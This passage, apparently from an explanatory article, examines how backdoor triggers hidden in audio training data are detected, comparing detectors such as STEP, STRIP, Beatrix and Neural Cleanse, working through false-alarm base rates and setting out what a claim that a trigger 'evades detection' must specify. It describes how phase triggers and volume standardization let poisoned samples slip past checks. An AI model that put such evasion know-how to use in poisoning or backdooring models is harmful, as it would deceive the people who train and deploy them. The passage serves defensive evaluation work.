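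The phase information is still in the file, so software can analyse it. Xiong and colleagues suggest that future detectors look for unusual delays between frequencies, or reverse a suspected phase change and check whether the model's answer changes. An inspector can't conclude from a normal spectrogram that a phase trigger is hard for every machine to find.

### Why rare triggers make false alarms costly

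A detector's detection rate, D, and false-positive rate, F, are the shares of poisoned and clean samples that it flags, like the hit and false-alarm rates of a suspicion survey. If a share π of the recordings is poisoned, then

share of flagged recordings that are poisoned = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this formula to 100,000 recordings and a hypothetical detector with STEP's average equal error rate, so D is 95.46% and F is 4.54%.

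| Share poisoned | Poisoned samples flagged | Clean samples flagged | Flagged samples that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,092 | 3,632 | 84% |
| 7% | 6,682 | 4,222 | 61% |
| 0.59% | 563 | 4,513 | 11% |
| 0.001% | About 1 | 4,540 | 0.02% |

The detector is equally good in every row. AUROC and the equal error rate don't depend on how many recordings are poisoned, so neither measure reveals the problem.

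How much false alarms matter depends on what the defender does next. Someone cleaning a training set could discard every flagged recording, and losing 4.5% of the clean data would probably do little harm. Missed samples could matter more, because at a poisoning rate of 0.59% the detector would leave 27 of them in the training set. Koffas and colleagues achieved high attack success rates with only 20 poisoned samples out of roughly 37,000 training recordings when the tone was long.

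A voice assistant is closer to the last row, because attackers are presumably rare among its users. With the same detector, it would reject about one ordinary command in 22. If one command in 100,000 contained a trigger, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001% for half of the flags to be correct.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many poisoned samples at such a strict threshold. If the scores of clean and poisoned samples followed normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 97.92% would catch about 71% of poisoned samples at a false-positive rate of 1%, and only about 42% at 0.1%. STEP's scores may not follow such curves, and its equal error rate is somewhat lower than they would predict. The paper sets its threshold by the false-positive rate but reports AUROC and equal error rates for the main test, so we can't tell how many poisoned samples STEP would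 catch at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### What a claim of machine stealth must specify

The claim that an attack "evades detection" means little unless readers know which detector was tested and what the defender could access. An attack might get past a company that can see only a model's answers but fail against one that can inspect the model's activations.

| Method | What the defender needs | What it flags |
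|---|---|---|
| Spectrum check | The recording | A recording |
| STEP | The model's answers and some clean recordings | A recording |
| STRIP | The model's output probabilities and some clean recordings | A recording |
| Beatrix | The model's activations and some clean recordings | A class |
| Neural Cleanse | The model's internal workings and some clean recordings | A class |

Of these methods, only the spectrum check works before anyone has trained a model. To use STRIP on a training set, a curator would first have to train a model on the suspect data.

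A claim that a trigger evades detection also needs the detector's false-positive rate. With a strict enough threshold, the detector will flag hardly anything, so almost any trigger will seem stealthy. For STRIP and STEP, researchers can estimate error rates by counting flagged recordings. Beatrix and Neural Cleanse judge the classes of a whole model, so estimating their error rates requires many backdoored models and many clean ones. GDBack's index of 1.71 is a single result, so it doesn't give a detection rate.

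Researchers should also show that the detector can find an easier trigger under the same conditions. SCALE-UP, one of the older detectors in the STEP comparison, changes a recording's volume and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. It performed at chance on all seven triggers, including the steady tone. The models adjusted every recording to a standard volume before classifying it, which cancelled SCALE-UP's change. On another model that skipped this step, SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 98%. If a new trigger had evaded SCALE-UP on the models that standardized volume, the result would not have been evidence that the trigger was stealthy.

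Lan and colleagues' whistles provide such a control for STRIP and Beatrix. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues report a comparable control for Neural Cleanse, so their triggers may be stealthy or the detector may work poorly on their models. Running Neural Cleanse on models with a whistle backdoor would help settle this.
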